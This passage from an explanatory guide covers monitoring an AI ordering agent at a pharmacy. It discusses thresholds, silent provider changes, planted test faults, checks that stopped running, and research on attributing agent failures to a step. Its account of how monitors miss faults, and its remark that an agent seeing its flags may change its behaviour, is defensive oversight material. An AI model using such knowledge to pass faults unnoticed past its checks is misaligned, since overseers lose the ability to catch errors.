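| New data source | The new supplier gives prices per box instead of per pack | Input faults for that source, and a new audit |
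| New threshold | The check raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults, or the reverse | The check, using saved runs |

The pharmacy can test a new threshold on saved runs as long as the agent never sees the flags. If the agent does see them, changing the threshold may also change its behaviour, so the pharmacy has to run the agent again.

Changes at an outside provider can be hard to notice. During Ye and Lin's study, an update to the service that hosted Qwen stopped the model from making proper tool calls when the required answer format was long, yet every request still returned a success code. After a change to the researchers' own tools, GPT-5.1 made more navigation calls on 10 of 11 comparable lookups. A monitor that flagged unusual numbers of calls might have raised false alarms. The log should therefore record the versions of both the model and each tool.

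Because the pharmacy may not hear about every change, it should also plant a few faults each week. This would quickly reveal checks that have stopped running, like the 67 in Wu's system that passed for months without examining anything.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

When 360 surplus packs of amoxicillin arrive, the pharmacist can work backwards through the trace from the order to the stock figure, checking whether each step's result was right given the information available. The agent's calculation was right, but the delivery note shows that the stock table was out of date.

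This separates the step that introduced the error from later steps that inherited it. Rafi (2026) proposes a search method with the same aim in *FALAT*. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example in which an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, makes a mistake when comparing two rankings at step 16, and therefore reports a wrong count at step 19.

Both methods also test whether correcting the suspected step would have led to success. The pharmacy can do this in the copy by changing the stock figure to 540 and running the agent again. If the agent orders nothing, the old figure caused the surplus.

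On its own, this test can miss a second fault. If the agent had used faulty arithmetic to order 3,600 packs from the outdated table, it would still order nothing once the figure was corrected to 540, and the faulty arithmetic could go unnoticed. So the pharmacist has to check each step against the information that step received, even after finding a correction that works.

A complete finding covers where the error began and who or what should have caught it:

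| | At fault if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The data was out of date, incomplete or wrongly labelled when the agent read it | Delivery notes, a shelf count or the original source |
| Agent | The action didn't follow from the data and instructions | The recorded requests and a recalculated quantity |
| Monitor | A check didn't run or didn't flag a fault it was meant to detect | The check's logged result, version and threshold |
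| Reviewer | A person had enough information to recognise the mistake but approved the order | A copy of the screen, the decision and the time it took |

The error behind the surplus amoxicillin began in the input data, and the action monitor wasn't at fault for passing an order that fitted that data. If the freshness check timed out and the software recorded "no flag", the monitoring failed too. If the check flagged the stock figure and the pharmacist approved the order without counting the stock on the shelf, the pharmacist is partly at fault. But if the screen didn't show the figure's age, the pharmacy should fix the screen before blaming the pharmacist.

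The pharmacy should agree on these rules before an incident, since people may otherwise choose the explanation that suits them, as Amazon's dispute over "user error" suggests. Ye and Lin did this for their agents. They attributed a fault to the tool if it returned wrong content, and to the agent's reasoning if the agent chose the wrong tool or skipped a verification. Their program for applying the rules agreed with a human on 24 of 27 runs, but it found only three of the six runs that the human considered faulty.

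Language models aren't reliable enough to identify the step that caused a failure without help either. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, reports that even frontier models did very badly on a benchmark for this task. In tests by He and colleagues, the best of several automated methods found the exact step at which an agent first relied on a planted fault in 45 of 88 runs. It also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 30 runs in which the agent had encountered the fault but hadn't relied on it.

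Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the exact step, so *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports accuracy separately for each. The pharmacy needs to know the step, because knowing only that the agent was at fault doesn't show whether to correct the column it reads or its arithmetic. The pharmacist can use a model to find likely steps, then confirm the cause by replaying the run. If the trace doesn't establish the cause, the pharmacist should record it as unknown and start logging the missing evidence for future runs.
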